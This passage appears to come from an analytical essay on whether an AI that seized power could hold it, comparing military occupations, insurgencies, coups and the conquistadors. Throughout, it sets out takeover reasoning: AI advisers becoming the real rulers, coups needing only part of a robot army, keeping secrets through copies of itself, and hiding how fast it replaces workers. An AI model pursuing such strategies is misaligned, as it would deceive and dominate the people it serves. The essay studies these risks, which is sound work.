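The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts and on robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. A ruler with both would hardly need people. But AI might well be able to replace officials long before it can replace miners, since much of an official's work is reading, writing and deciding. A new AI ruler could then have as many AI tax inspectors and police analysts as its computers could run, but might still need people to dig, drive and climb telephone poles.

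No conqueror in these studies needed local workers but not local officials. Germany needed French officials to collect the money as well as French workers to produce the goods. If an occupier didn't need officials, the local collaborators Robinson describes would have much less to bargain with. Liberman's argument would apply better to such an occupier, because it rests on workers' need for wages and food.

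### Advantages an AI ruler might have

Cheap surveillance would undermine more of these findings than any other advantage. *Wars of None* (Meserole 2018) reviews research by Eli Berman, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro, who see insurgency as a contest over what civilians know. They found that mobile phones seemed to reduce insurgent attacks in Iraq because people could report insurgents anonymously. Meserole suggests that governments with enough cameras and computing power could stop relying on civilians for information altogether. He thought China was already moving in this direction in Xinjiang.

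Lyall and Wilson blame mechanized armies' poor record on how little soldiers deal with local people, so their finding is not necessarily a warning for every ruler that relies on machines. An AI that talked to every worker through an earpiece would have more daily contact with the population than any nineteenth-century army did. If it mainly watched from drones, it would have less, and might repeat the mistakes of the 4th Infantry Division in Iraq.

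An AI ruler would also have no voters or families at home waiting for soldiers to return. It would not need to leave, so it would not have to build a government that could survive its departure. Occupied peoples have often won by outlasting a foreign government's patience, but that strategy would probably fail against an AI ruler.

People might not know whom they were serving. Nationalists resent foreign rulers because they can see that the rulers are foreign, but workers whose orders came from a familiar company or ministry might see nothing to resist. Kokotajlo made an early version of this argument in his 2020 essay on the conquistadors. In the war he imagined, humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down the people who don't.

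The conquistadors also relied on local people. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, but by the final attack on the Aztec capital in 1521 he had roughly 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk later in 2020, Kokotajlo called military takeover a "diplomatic process" of convincing people to obey, in which each victory brings more allies for the next.

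Davidson makes a similar point about coups, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so a small group can succeed if it convinces everyone that it has already won. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10 percent of a robot army took part and the rest did nothing.

Secrecy would be easier for an AI than for human conspirators. If a hundred people know a secret and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year (invented figures), it has about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of lasting the year. An AI working through copies of itself would not have to tell anyone. Somebody might still notice that the orders made no sense for the company or ministry that issued them.

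### Reasons to doubt that control would be easy

Surveillance has to be very accurate to keep punishment selective. Suppose an AI ruler watches 10 million workers, of whom 10,000 are saboteurs, and detects 90 percent of the saboteurs. If it also wrongly accuses 1 percent of the other workers, it will punish 9,000 guilty people and almost 100,000 innocent ones. Most workers would then see little connection between obeying and staying safe, and Kalyvas expects violence to backfire in that situation. If it wrongly accused only one in 10,000 innocent workers, about nine in ten of the people it punished would be guilty.

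The places where an AI ruler most needed people would also be good targets for sabotage, as the railways were in occupied France. It would depend on power lines, substations, data centres and chip factories, none of which can move. Its surveillance network would be vulnerable too. Meserole notes that the Taliban and the Nigerian insurgents Boko Haram repeatedly attacked mobile phone towers, even though phones helped them to communicate. If the AI still needed people to repair its cameras and cables, they could also damage the equipment and claim that the weather had done it.

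Lee's point about dispersed workers makes this worse for the ruler. Tens of millions of people spread across mines, forests and ports are harder to watch than a thousand in one guarded compound. If one in a thousand were a saboteur, a workforce of 30 million would include 30,000 saboteurs, compared with one in a workforce of a thousand. But each person in the small workforce would be harder to replace, which would give them a different kind of power.

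Brooks's point about supervising skilled workers would apply less to an AI that understood the work better than the workers did. But an AI that still relied on people's tacit knowledge could not be sure that a broken machine was really beyond repair.

Divided loyalties could be a problem even without human officials, because there might be several AI rulers. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a LessWrong essay, argues that a group of AI systems might attack before it was strong enough, for fear that a rival group would act first. It would then need human allies, and might use terror to get them, as Cortés did. People could try to play the groups against each other. They could also be driven to cooperate with an AI that protected them from a rival. Edelstein thinks fear of the Soviet Union helped the Americans in Japan in a similar way.

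Better technology could also help the resistance. Meserole expects AI to strengthen insurgents in weak states, where they could buy or build capable drones, and to strengthen governments in stronger ones. It is unclear whether an AI's early rule would resemble a weak state or a stronger one, since a violent seizure of power might destroy many of the institutions and networks the AI needed.

The conquistadors are also weaker evidence about holding power than about seizing it. One reader of the talk doubted that newly conquered land yields more than holding it requires, and Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had immediately sent local armies against neighbouring peoples. Another reader pointed out that the Spanish at first left local elites and systems of tribute in place and took a very long time to govern more directly. That reader said the last indigenous rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933.

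### A promise that would be hard to believe

An occupier has to convince people that it will leave, whereas an AI ruler that still needed workers would have to convince them that it would treat them well once it no longer needed them. Each new robot would reduce the workers' bargaining power, so those who understood this would have reason to refuse to work while the ruler still needed them. The ruler would have reason to hide how quickly it was replacing them, or to offer them something it could not easily take back.

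The LessWrong essay suggests that AI systems might keep their promises to people, perhaps to gain a reputation for honesty and for treating their friends fairly. Such a reputation would matter only if there were others whose opinion the AI systems cared about. The essay also says that the Spanish gave their local allies substantial long-term benefits, whereas Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. Both descriptions fit the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, who kept special privileges for centuries under Spanish rule but never regained their independence.
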